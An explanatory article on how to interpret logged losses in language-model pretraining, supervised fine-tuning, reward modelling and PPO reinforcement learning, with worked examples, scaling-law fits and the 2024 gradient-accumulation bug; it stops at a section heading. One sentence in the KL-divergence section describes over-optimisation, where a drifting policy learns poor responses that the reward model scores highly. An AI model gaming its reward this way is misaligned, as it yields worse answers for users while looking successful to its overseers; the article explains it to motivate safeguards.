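# How to read training losses in language model pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

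## The training stages of a language model and what a loss is for

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers train it in stages, and at every stage the training software logs the loss, which is the number the training algorithm lowers. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the loss measures how well the model predicts text. In reinforcement learning, it is a tool for computing the next update, and its value is a poor guide to whether the model is improving.

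### Tokens, parameters and gradients

A model handles text in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a decent model might put 0.9 on "Paris" and spread the remaining 0.1 over tens of thousands of alternatives. To produce text, software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes this loop step by step. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, which is why log-probabilities appear in nearly every formula in this subject.

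The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. OpenAI's GPT-3, the starting point for several examples below, has 175 billion parameters in its largest version. The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if only that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the slopes and repeats.

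A model with a single parameter θ illustrates how training lowers the loss. Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no", and the model gives "yes" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The next token in the training text is "yes", so the loss is −ln p. At θ = 0, p is 0.5, the loss is 0.693 and its slope is −0.5. With a step size of 1, training subtracts the slope from θ, which moves θ to 0.5, raises p to 0.62 and lowers the loss to 0.474. Real training adjusts billions of parameters this way, using large batches of text and more elaborate rules for the step size.

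### The stages in order

Most descriptions of the pipeline start from InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models built on GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the stages in order: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and reinforcement learning.

Pretraining starts from random parameters and adjusts all of them on billions or trillions of tokens of varied text, so that each actual next token becomes more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, states the goal as maximising the summed log-probability of the tokens in the corpus. Optimisers conventionally minimise, so code negates this quantity and usually logs the average per token, which is the cross-entropy loss. The same sign flip occurs at every later stage. It causes no confusion in pretraining because a log-probability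 is never positive, so the loss is never negative.

Many developers now add a midtraining phase. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines this as a phase between pretraining and posttraining that mixes more specialised material, such as code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text, with general pretraining data. It is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. The loss is ordinarily the same next-token loss as in pretraining, computed on a different data mixture.

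Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from the pretrained parameters and trains the model on prompts paired with example responses. The logged number is again the cross-entropy loss, but it usually covers only the response. In Xiao and Zhu's example, the prompt is an instruction to square a number and the input 2, and the response is "The result is 4". The model processes the whole sequence, but only the tokens in "The result is 4" count towards the loss. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage, some from users of OpenAI's API and some written by their labelers, who also wrote the example responses.

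The next stage trains a reward model, a separate network, on human comparisons. Labelers rank several responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of four to nine responses for each of 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model starts from a language model but outputs a single score for a prompt and response instead of next-token probabilities. Training adjusts the network to score the preferred response in each pair higher, and the logged loss measures how well the scores predict those preferences. The team used 6-billion-parameter reward models throughout, partly to save computation and partly because training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

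Reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model and uses prompts without human labels (31,000 for InstructGPT). The model writes responses and the reward model scores them. The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. PPO also trains a critic, or value function, which predicts the reward still to come from a given point in a response. A run therefore logs at least two losses, one for the language model (the policy) and one for the critic, along with the average reward-model score.

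This order is a template, and recent developers depart from it freely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collects several later recipes:

- Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check.
- DeepSeek R1 alternated the stages: a first round of fine-tuning on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, large-scale reinforcement learning, a second fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and reinforcement learning again.
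- Some 2026 models train a set of specialists with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distil them into one final model.

So "the SFT loss" of a current model may refer to any of several phases. Compute is also shifting toward post-training. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and that post-training compute has grown dramatically since.

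### Policy, reward, rollout and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, so the policy is the model's next-token distribution. The reward is a number for how good the outcome was. In the standard setup, the reward model scores only complete responses, so a 300-token response gets one score, at its end.

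A rollout is a batch of responses that the current policy has produced and the reward model has scored. The next few updates use that batch. Lambert also uses the word for a single prompt with its completion. The batch sense is more useful for reading logs because policy losses are computed over batches.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

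$$D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose a reference model answers "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and a policy has shifted to 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no". The divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The divergence is never negative, and it would be zero if the policy had stayed at 0.5. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping them gives 0.223 nats.

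InstructGPT's training subtracted a penalty of this kind from the reward at every token, with the SFT model as the reference. The penalty is used because a reward model only approximates human judgement. A policy that drifts far enough from its starting point can learn to produce poor responses that the reward model scores highly, which is called over-optimisation.

### Two jobs for one number

A loss can supply the gradient that the optimiser uses to update the parameters. It can also measure performance, so that a person reading the log can tell whether training is working. In supervised training, the same loss does both, because the aim is to predict fixed text and the loss measures how badly the model does so. Developers also compute the loss on text outside the training set to check whether the model is merely memorising.

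Even on held-out data, the loss measures only prediction. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes over the data. The held-out loss showed overfitting after the first pass, but further passes still improved both reward model scores and human preference ratings. The loss measured prediction correctly, but they wanted responses that people preferred, so they chose their final SFT models by reward model score.

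In reinforcement learning, the loss no longer measures performance. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the chapter on policy optimisation in its Spinning Up guide, gives this as one of two differences between a policy-gradient loss and an ordinary one. The other is that the data distribution depends on the parameters.

The dependence on parameters comes from the source of the text. A pretraining corpus stays the same whatever the model does, so losses at different points in training are measured on the same kind of text. In reinforcement learning, the policy at step 1,000 writes the responses in the batch for step 1,000, so when the loss changes, the responses and their scores have changed too.

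The one-parameter model from above illustrates that the loss does not measure performance. Suppose "yes" is now the right answer, with reward 1, and "no" is the wrong one, with reward 0. The expected reward is then p, the probability of "yes". OpenAI's sample code computes the loss as minus the average of log-probability times reward. In a large batch, a fraction p of the answers are "yes" and each contributes −ln p, while the rest contribute nothing, so the loss is −p ln p. With the batch held fixed, the slope of the loss in θ is −p(1 − p), and the slope of the expected reward is p(1 − p). These slopes are equal and opposite, so the optimiser moves θ in the direction that raises the expected reward when it follows the loss downhill.

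The value of the loss depends on how the answers are scored. Rescoring them as 0 for right and −1 for wrong leaves the ranking of policies and the expected gradient unchanged, but changes the loss to (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Probability of the right answer | Loss with rewards 1 and 0 | Loss with rewards 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.230 | −0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.347 | −0.347 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | −0.230 |

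The policy improves with every row, but the loss rises and then falls in the middle column, and falls and then rises in the right-hand column, where it is always negative. A reader therefore cannot tell a good run from a bad one by the loss curve alone.

The match between the gradients also holds only at the parameters that generated the batch. After one step the policy has changed, and the old responses no longer represent it. OpenAI warns that performance will usually collapse if someone keeps minimising the loss on one batch. With negative rewards, for example, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the sampled bad answers shrinks towards zero. In a real model that probability shifts to other answers, quite possibly worse ones that the batch did not contain. PPO limits how much a policy can gain by moving away from the one that generated the batch, which makes several updates per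 batch workable, but the loss is still not a measure of performance.

The arithmetic above supports the statement in OpenAI's chapter that "The loss function means nothing". Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, contradicts this by describing the average policy loss as "indicating how well the policy is performing". Its practical advice further down the page is sounder, and tells users to watch the reward after the KL penalty, which should keep rising if training works.

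The critic's loss is an exception within the same stage. It is the squared error between predicted and observed reward, so a lower value means that the critic, not the language model, is predicting better.

The table below compares the losses. Two of its starting values can be calculated directly. An untrained model that spreads probability evenly over a 50,000-token vocabulary has a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, and an untrained reward model that gives two responses equal scores has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. "Advantage" in the fourth row means how much better a token turned out than the critic predicted.

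| Stage | Loss in words | Unit | Value at the start | Lowest possible value | Does lower mean better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Average negative log-probability of each actual next token | Nats per token | About 10.8 for 50,000 tokens | On new text, the text's own unpredictability, which is above 0 | Yes, at predicting text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The same, over response tokens only | Nats per token | The pretrained model's loss on the example responses | As above for new responses; near 0 on memorised ones | Yes, at predicting the examples; not reliably at answering well |
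| Reward model | Average negative log-probability of the human's choice in each pair | Nats per comparison | About 0.69 | 0, or higher where labelers disagree | Yes, at predicting human choices |
| Reinforcement learning, policy (PPO) | Minus the average advantage, weighted by how far each token's probability has changed, with a limit on the change | That of the advantage; a pure number after rescaling | Near 0 if the advantages average zero | No universal floor; it depends on the batch and can be negative | No |
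| Reinforcement learning, critic | Average squared gap between predicted and observed reward | Reward squared | Depends on the scale of the reward | 0, or higher where outcomes vary by chance | Only for the critic's predictions |

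## Cross-entropy loss in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the same formula. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where p_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the token at position t, given the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. The terms are 0.693, 2.303 and 0.105 nats, and their average is 1.03. The one badly predicted token supplies three quarters of the total.

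The loss is never negative for text because tokens are discrete, and the model gives each one a probability of at most 1. A negative value in a pretraining or SFT log therefore points to a bug, or to some other term that the software has added to the cross-entropy. The loss can be negative for a model of a continuous quantity, such as the amplitude of a sound wave, because the model outputs a probability density, which can exceed 1. For example, a uniform density on an interval of width 0.1 has height 10, which gives a loss of −ln 10, or about −2.3.

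### Where the loss starts and how low it can go

A model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. At random initialisation the scores are all close to zero, so every token gets a probability of about 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, and the loss is close to ln V. This is 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 11.8 for one of 128,000.

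The initial loss differs slightly from ln V because the initial scores vary around zero. If they follow a normal distribution with variance s², the average exponentiated score is e^(s²/2), and the expected loss is about ln V + s²/2. A variance of 1 adds half a nat, so a first logged loss a little above ln V is ordinary. A loss of 30 suggests badly scaled initial parameters, and a loss of 3 suggests that the software loaded trained parameters or gave the model access to the tokens it was supposed to predict.

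At the other end, the loss on new text cannot average less than the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. Write P for the true distribution of the next token and Q for the model's. The expected loss then splits in two:

$$-\sum_x P(x)\ln Q(x) = -\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x) + D_{KL}(P\|Q).$$

The first term on the right is the entropy, which doesn't depend on the model. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose the next token is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. The entropy is 0.611 nats. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has a higher expected loss, 0.765, even though it correctly ranks "yes" as more likely. Cross-entropy penalises overconfidence heavily,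 and training pushes the model's probabilities towards the true ones.

The entropy floor applies to the average loss on new text. A model can bring its loss on a finite training set close to zero by memorising it. The entropy of human writing is unknown because nobody knows its true distribution. The best existing model's loss on new text gives an upper bound on that entropy, and estimates below that bound come from extrapolation.

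### Perplexity and bits per byte

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L, so it contains the same information on a different scale. A loss of 2.0 nats is a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. An untrained model has a perplexity close to its vocabulary size. A small change in loss changes perplexity by about the same fraction, so a drop of 0.01 nats lowers perplexity by about 1%.

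Both numbers are per token, which is a problem when two models cut text into tokens differently. A tokeniser with longer tokens leaves fewer predictions to make, and each of them is harder. Bits per byte removes the dependence by dividing the total loss by the length of the raw text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2 \times \text{average bytes per token}}.$$

The table works this through for two models on the same million bytes of text.

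| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, nats per token | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 217,391 |
| Total loss, nats | 500,000 | 478,261 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model B has the higher loss and perplexity, but it gives the whole text a higher probability, so it is the better predictor. A compression program using the model's probabilities could store the text in about 90 kilobytes with model A and 86 with model B.

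Comparing two models by bits per byte requires the same text for both. Bits per byte is not comparable across languages, because UTF-8 uses one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters.

### What moves a pretraining curve besides learning

Each point on a training curve comes from a different batch of text, so some jitter is unavoidable. Larger movements can come from the data, the optimiser settings or how the software feeds text to the model.

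Code usually has a lower loss per token than prose, because so much of it is fixed syntax and repeated names. Suppose a model's loss is 1.0 nats per token on code and 2.6 on web pages. If 20% of the tokens in a batch are code, the logged loss is 2.28. If the developers raise that share to 40%, the logged loss immediately falls to 1.96, even though the model is no better at either kind of text. A midtraining phase that brings in more code can cause this kind of drop. Developers can check whether the model has improved by tracking its loss on a fixed held-out set for each kind of text.

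Most pretraining runs reduce the learning rate, which is the size of the optimiser's steps, towards the end, and this lowers the loss. Each step follows a noisy gradient estimated from a sample of text, so large steps keep the parameters moving around a good solution without settling into it. For a single parameter w with loss E + ½hw², step size η and gradient noise of variance σ², this movement adds about ησ²/4 to the loss on average, so the excess shrinks in proportion to the step size. The late drop in loss is a real improvement in prediction, but it does not mean that the model has begun to learn faster. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run also looks worse than a model whose schedule ended at the same number of tokens, because the checkpoint's learning rate has not yet decayed as far.

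The field may have wasted some money by misreading unfinished training runs. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this advice to extrapolation from early, unconverged stages of training. That is probably only part of the explanation, since *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that traced the disagreement over how to allocate compute to parameter counting, the compute attributed to the last layer, warm-up and optimiser tuning.

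When a model trains on the same data more than once, its training loss falls partly because it has memorized some of the data. Held-out loss falls more slowly, stalls or rises, so the two curves separate. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the rise occurs when the model is very large relative to the data.

Context length affects the average loss because the model has little context for predicting the first tokens of a window. Suppose the first 100 tokens of every window average 3.5 nats and all later ones average 2.4. A 500-token window then averages 2.62 nats and a 4,000-token window 2.43, so lengthening the windows lowers the loss by 0.19 nats with no change to the parameters. In practice, if the model wasn't trained on positions that far into a window, the loss may jump before it settles at the lower level.

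### Scaling laws and the irreducible term

A scaling law is a formula fitted to the final losses of many training runs, which developers use to predict the loss of a larger run before paying for it. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted the form that most later work starts from:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model's finite size, the third is the loss due to the finite amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The team trained over 400 models and fitted the five constants to the logarithms of the observed losses, using an error measure that limits the influence of outliers. The fitted value of E was about 1.69 nats. The law is usually named after Chinchilla,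 the team's best-known model.

At a fixed model size, more data can lower the loss only to E + A/N^α, so each size has its own floor. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds this pattern in Pythia, a family of open models in eight sizes, where each model's loss curve flattens towards a positive constant that is lower for larger models. Leaving this constant out of a fit gives the wrong rate of improvement. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, a plot of loss against compute on logarithmic axes is close to a straight line only far above the floor. A bend near the floor may therefore be what the formula predicts.

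Hoffmann's team wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". That is the right reading of the formula, but the fitted number is much less certain than it looks, partly because it is specific to one corpus and one tokeniser. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) fits the same form to a different corpus and describes E as inherent to the dataset.

The constants also depend on details of the fitting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the original data for a replication and found that the published constants fit those data poorly. The published confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow, because the optimiser had stopped too early. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring. It found three possible ways of counting the original models' parameters,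 differing by up to 15.2%, and none of the five constants changed significantly between them. When Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues deliberately added or subtracted a constant of up to about 40 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest model, the estimated loss floor, E, varied from 1.565 to 1.897, a range of about a third of a nat. The advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which was their main interest, survived most of their tests, so advice about how to divide a budget can hold even when the estimate of E changes this much.

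The choice of formula matters more than any of this. In the Chinchilla form, the benefit of extra data is the same whatever the size of the model. Videau and colleagues estimated from measured losses how the benefit of data changes with model size, and found that it does change. They therefore added one exponent, k, that couples the two terms:

$$L(N,D) = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E.$$

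Setting k to 1 gives the Chinchilla form. They fitted both versions to their own grid of 134 configurations, holding back some of the largest for testing. The grid spans 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 million to 316 billion tokens. The table shows the rounded constants, and its last two columns show predictions calculated from them at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Form | A | B | α | β | k | E | Loss at 1 billion parameters | Loss at 1 trillion parameters |
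|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5.0 × 10² | 7.1 × 10² | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.64 | 1.85 |
| Coupled | 5.3 × 10⁶ | 7.1 × 10⁶ | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.14 | 2.64 | 1.51 |

Within the range of the data, the two formulas give the same loss to two decimal places, but they differ in how much of that 2.64 is irreducible. The irreducible part is 1.75 nats in the Chinchilla form and 1.14 in the coupled form, so far outside the data their predicted losses differ by a third of a nat. At a trillion parameters, the coupled form predicts a loss well below 1.75 nats, which is impossible under the Chinchilla form.

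On three runs of 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters that Videau and colleagues held out, the coupled form had an average error of 0.70%, compared with 5.17% for the Chinchilla form. At a loss near 2, a 5% error is 0.1 nats, which is large in pretraining. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the coupled form has no advantage, and the fit shows almost no coupling.

The better predictions do not show that 1.14 is the entropy of text. On a second, larger grid, the coupled form put E at 0.03, where the Chinchilla form gave 0.45, and the team explicitly declines to conclude that the loss floor is essentially zero. They explain that k and E trade off, because a slowly decaying term and a constant look alike over a limited range and none of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off. The data therefore constrain the sum of the term and the constant, but not how much each contributes.

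Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that the problem persists even when the formula is fixed. The usual procedure starts a search from a grid of guesses and returns the best fit. Using the Chinchilla form on four published sets of runs, they looked for other constants that match the observed losses at least as well as the returned fit. At 300 times the largest training compute, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of that spread comes from poor searching, because the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. But on synthetic data, where they could guarantee that both fits were within 1% of the best possible, the compute estimates still differed by a factor of 75.

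So there is little evidence for a statement such as "this model is 0.1 nats above the entropy of text", because E is an intercept estimated from runs far from it. Scaling laws are more useful for short extrapolations. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla form describes the original data well when fitted to all of it, but that its predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs widens.

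The form also leaves out overfitting, because D counts training tokens as if each were new. *Practical Scaling Laws* adds a term for it:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \quad\text{where}\quad h = c\,N^{\gamma}D^{-\delta} + a\,N^{-\alpha} + b\,T^{-\beta}.$$

T is the amount of training, separate from the amount of data D, and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing useful. The three parts of h represent a model that is too large for the data, a model that is too small, and too little training. As h grows, the loss rises toward L₀ but does not exceed it. The Chinchilla form instead predicts that an infinitely large model trained on a small dataset would do very well. The law with h describes the lowest held-out loss that a run reaches, which is where a developer would stop training, so a logged loss curve that has turned upward will be above the prediction.

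### Which tokens count in supervised fine-tuning

In SFT the logarithms are the same and the average changes. It usually covers only the response, and the software arranges this by multiplying each term by a mask m_t, which is 1 for response tokens and 0 for prompt tokens and padding:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\sum_t m_t}.$$

If a prompt has 30 tokens at 2.5 nats each and the response has 10 tokens at 0.8 nats each, the average loss is 83/40, or 2.08, over all 40 tokens and 0.80 over the response alone. For the same model and example, including prompt tokens in the average raises the logged loss by a factor of 2.6. Prompts tend to have higher loss because a user could ask about anything, whereas a response follows from the question.

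The unmasked loss also changes less as the model improves on the responses. If training halves the loss on response tokens, the masked loss falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but the unmasked loss falls only from 2.08 to 1.98. A nearly flat unmasked SFT curve may therefore come from a run that is learning the responses well.

A mask can also hide a failure. Sequences in a batch have different lengths, so the software fills the short ones with a padding token and masks it. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) warn against the common shortcut of using the end-of-text token as padding. The mask then also removes the real end-of-text token, so the model never learns to stop. The loss doesn't show this because it leaves the masked prediction out of the average. The problem appears only when the model generates text, such as a summary that continues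 past its natural end.

Huang and colleagues used one set-up to fine-tune models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same 116,722 summaries of Reddit posts. As expected, the larger models had lower SFT losses throughout. The larger models' summaries also overlapped more with the human-written ones.

### The step down at each new epoch

An epoch is one pass over the training set. SFT datasets are small, so developers often make several passes. The training curve then looks like a staircase, with a sudden drop at the start of each epoch and a gentler slope in between.

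During the first epoch, every example is new to the model, and the software computes the loss on each batch before updating the parameters, so the curve is in effect a held-out loss. From the first batch of the second epoch, the model has already trained on every example once, and the loss is lower because the model partly remembers the responses. Since this is true of every batch in the second epoch, the loss drops all at once at the start, and the drop does not continue through the epoch. The curve drops again at the start of the third epoch, when the model has seen every example twice.

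Suppose the training loss ends the first epoch at 1.00 and begins the second at 0.75. The loss drops because the model has memorised some of the examples it saw in the first epoch, not because it suddenly became better at writing responses. The held-out loss would not jump at the boundary, and the gap between the two losses is a fair measure of memorisation. If the held-out loss also jumps, something else changed there, perhaps a learning-rate schedule that restarts with each epoch. Heavy smoothing makes the sudden drop in training loss look gradual, which is easy to mistake for steady progress. The held-out loss may even rise in later epochs, as it did for InstructGPT, but a rise does not show whether the answers are getting worse.

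Pretraining curves seldom show a staircase, because many runs make at most about one pass over most of their text. When developers repeat some sources more often than others, the repeats occur at different times.

### Averaging by token or by response

After masking, there is still a choice of how to weight the remaining tokens. For example, if a batch has a 10-token response with an average loss of 2.0 nats per token and a 90-token response with an average of 0.5, averaging over all 100 tokens gives (20 + 45)/100 = 0.65. Averaging within each response first, and then across the two responses, gives (2.0 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25.

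Both numbers are correct, but they correspond to different training objectives. In the token average, each token has a weight of 1/100, so the long response has nine tenths of the total weight. In the response average, each token in the short response has a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long one has a weight of 1/180, a ratio of nine to one. A developer who wants crisp short answers might prefer the response average. The choice changes the gradients as well as the reported loss, so two runs that use different averages produce different models, and their losses are not on the same scale.

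In general, if response i has m_i tokens and an average loss of ℓ_i, then

$$\text{response average} - \text{token average} = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(m,\ell)}{\bar m},$$

where Cov is the covariance between length and loss across the batch and m̄ is the average length. The two averages agree when length and loss are unrelated. The response average is higher when short responses are harder to predict per token, as in the example, where the covariance is −30, the average length 50 and the difference 0.6.

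### The gradient-accumulation error of October 2024

For years, common training libraries switched between these averages by accident because of gradient accumulation, which allows training on batches too large for a GPU's memory. The software splits the batch into mini-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients up and updates the parameters once. In Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, the current manual page for its Transformers library, four mini-batches of 8 sequences replace a batch of 32. The result should be the same as with the full batch.

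It was not the same, because the libraries computed the average loss per token within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages, which gave a mini-batch with few response tokens as much weight as one with many. If every mini-batch holds a single response, the result is exactly the response average. For the two-response batch above, the logged loss would be 0.65 if the batch were processed whole and 1.25 if it were processed one response at a time, with the same data, parameters and other settings.

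A researcher named Zhaofeng noticed the discrepancy in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. The developers of Unsloth, a fine-tuning library, then found the cause. In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael (2024) kept the effective batch at 16 sequences and varied how many pieces they split it into. More pieces always gave a higher training loss. The fault was in the denominator, the token count, rather than in rounding errors in the additions, which was a popular explanation. When they removed the division by token count, the curves for all the splits coincided.

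Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), published a day later by the maintainers of Transformers, explains that the total loss across all the mini-batches should be divided by the total number of non-padding tokens in them. The loss function now returns a sum instead of an average, and the software divides that sum by the token count for the whole batch. This change corrected both the logged loss and the gradient.

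Unsloth's report claims to prove that the faulty method always gives a higher loss when lengths differ, but the proof assumes that every sequence has the same total loss, which means shorter sequences have a higher loss per token. If the example is reversed, so that the 10-token response has a loss of 0.5 and the 90-token response has a loss of 2.0, the faulty average is still 1.25 but the correct one is 1.85. The direction of the error depends on the covariance between length and loss, so the higher losses in Unsloth's experiments reflect the data used and may not hold in other runs.

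The report also says the error affected everyone's pretraining. That seems doubtful for the usual set-up, where documents are packed end to end so that every window has the same number of tokens, which makes the two averages equal. Fine-tuning was much more susceptible, because responses vary from a word to several pages and masking makes the token counts even more uneven. The same problem can arise when several GPUs each average over their own share of a batch.

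It is harder to say how much the error damaged finished models. Daniel and Michael trained a small set of add-on weights with the full batch and again with various splits, then measured the distance between the results. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the batch was split into more pieces, compared with 0.0068 for rounding error alone. These distances show that the trained weights differed, but not whether the models' answers got worse.

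According to Hugging Face's manual page, the software returns to its old behaviour of dividing by the number of mini-batches if a user supplies a custom loss function that doesn't accept the token count for the whole batch. The library now leaves the first token of each sequence out of that count, because there is nothing before it to predict it from. A 40-token sequence without masking contains only 39 predictions, so dividing by 40 would understate the loss by 2.5%.

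Comparing an SFT log from before the repair with a newer one therefore requires the mini-batch size and the number of accumulation steps as well as the loss. If the old run split its batches into mini-batches and its responses varied in length, a gap of several tenths of a nat may come entirely from how the loss was averaged.

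## The losses of reward models and of direct preference optimisation

A reward model is trained to predict which of two responses a person will prefer, and its loss is the cross-entropy of that prediction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model.

### The pairwise loss

A reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that a labeler prefers the first response:

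$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma(\Delta), \quad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), y_w is the response the labeler chose and y_l is the one they rejected. The difference Δ, called the margin, is the log odds of the choice. A margin of 1 means odds of e to 1, or a probability of 0.73. The loss for the pair is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the labeler's actual choice:

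$$L = -\ln\sigma(\Delta) = \ln(1 + e^{-\Delta}).$$

| Margin Δ | Probability given to the labeler's choice | Loss, nats |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.049 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| +3 | 0.95 | 0.049 |

In real runs, the loss starts close to ln 2, or about 0.693, which is its value when the margin is zero. It usually starts a little higher because a randomly initialised output layer gives the two responses slightly different scores. If the initial margins have a small variance s², this adds about s²/8 to the average loss.

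Ordering a pair correctly can lower its loss by at most 0.693 nats compared with a coin toss, while a confident mistake produces a loss roughly equal to the size of its margin. Suppose a reward model orders 70% of pairs correctly, and every margin is +1 or −1. Its loss is 0.613. If all its scores double, it still orders 70% correctly, but its loss rises to 0.727, worse than a coin toss. A rising held-out loss with steady accuracy therefore usually means the model is overconfident.

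When labelers rank more than two responses to a prompt, each ranking yields several pairs, and the loss depends on the weight given to each pair. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the pairs from a prompt, so a nine-way ranking with 36 pairs counts as much as a four-way ranking with 6.

### The floor set by labeler disagreement

Labelers disagree, and no reward model can predict which way a disagreement will go. If labelers prefer one response with probability 0.75 in every pair, the best possible margin is ln 3, or 1.10, and the average loss is

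$$-0.75\ln 0.75 - 0.25\ln 0.25 = 0.562 \text{ nats}.$$

More confidence raises the loss. A model with a margin of 5 in the right direction on all these pairs would have an average loss of 1.26. As with text, the loss on memorised training data can fall below the floor.

Measured agreement between labelers gives a rough estimate of the floor. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, this rate would mean that each labeler, choosing independently, had a 0.84 probability of picking the more popular response, and the floor would be 0.45 nats. The same rate could also come from a mixture in which 55% of pairs are toss-ups and the rest are unanimous. The floor would then be 0.38 nats, and the best achievable accuracy would be 73% instead of 84%. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't determine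 the floor, and a reward model with 70% accuracy may have a lot of room for improvement or almost none.

### The arbitrary zero of a reward

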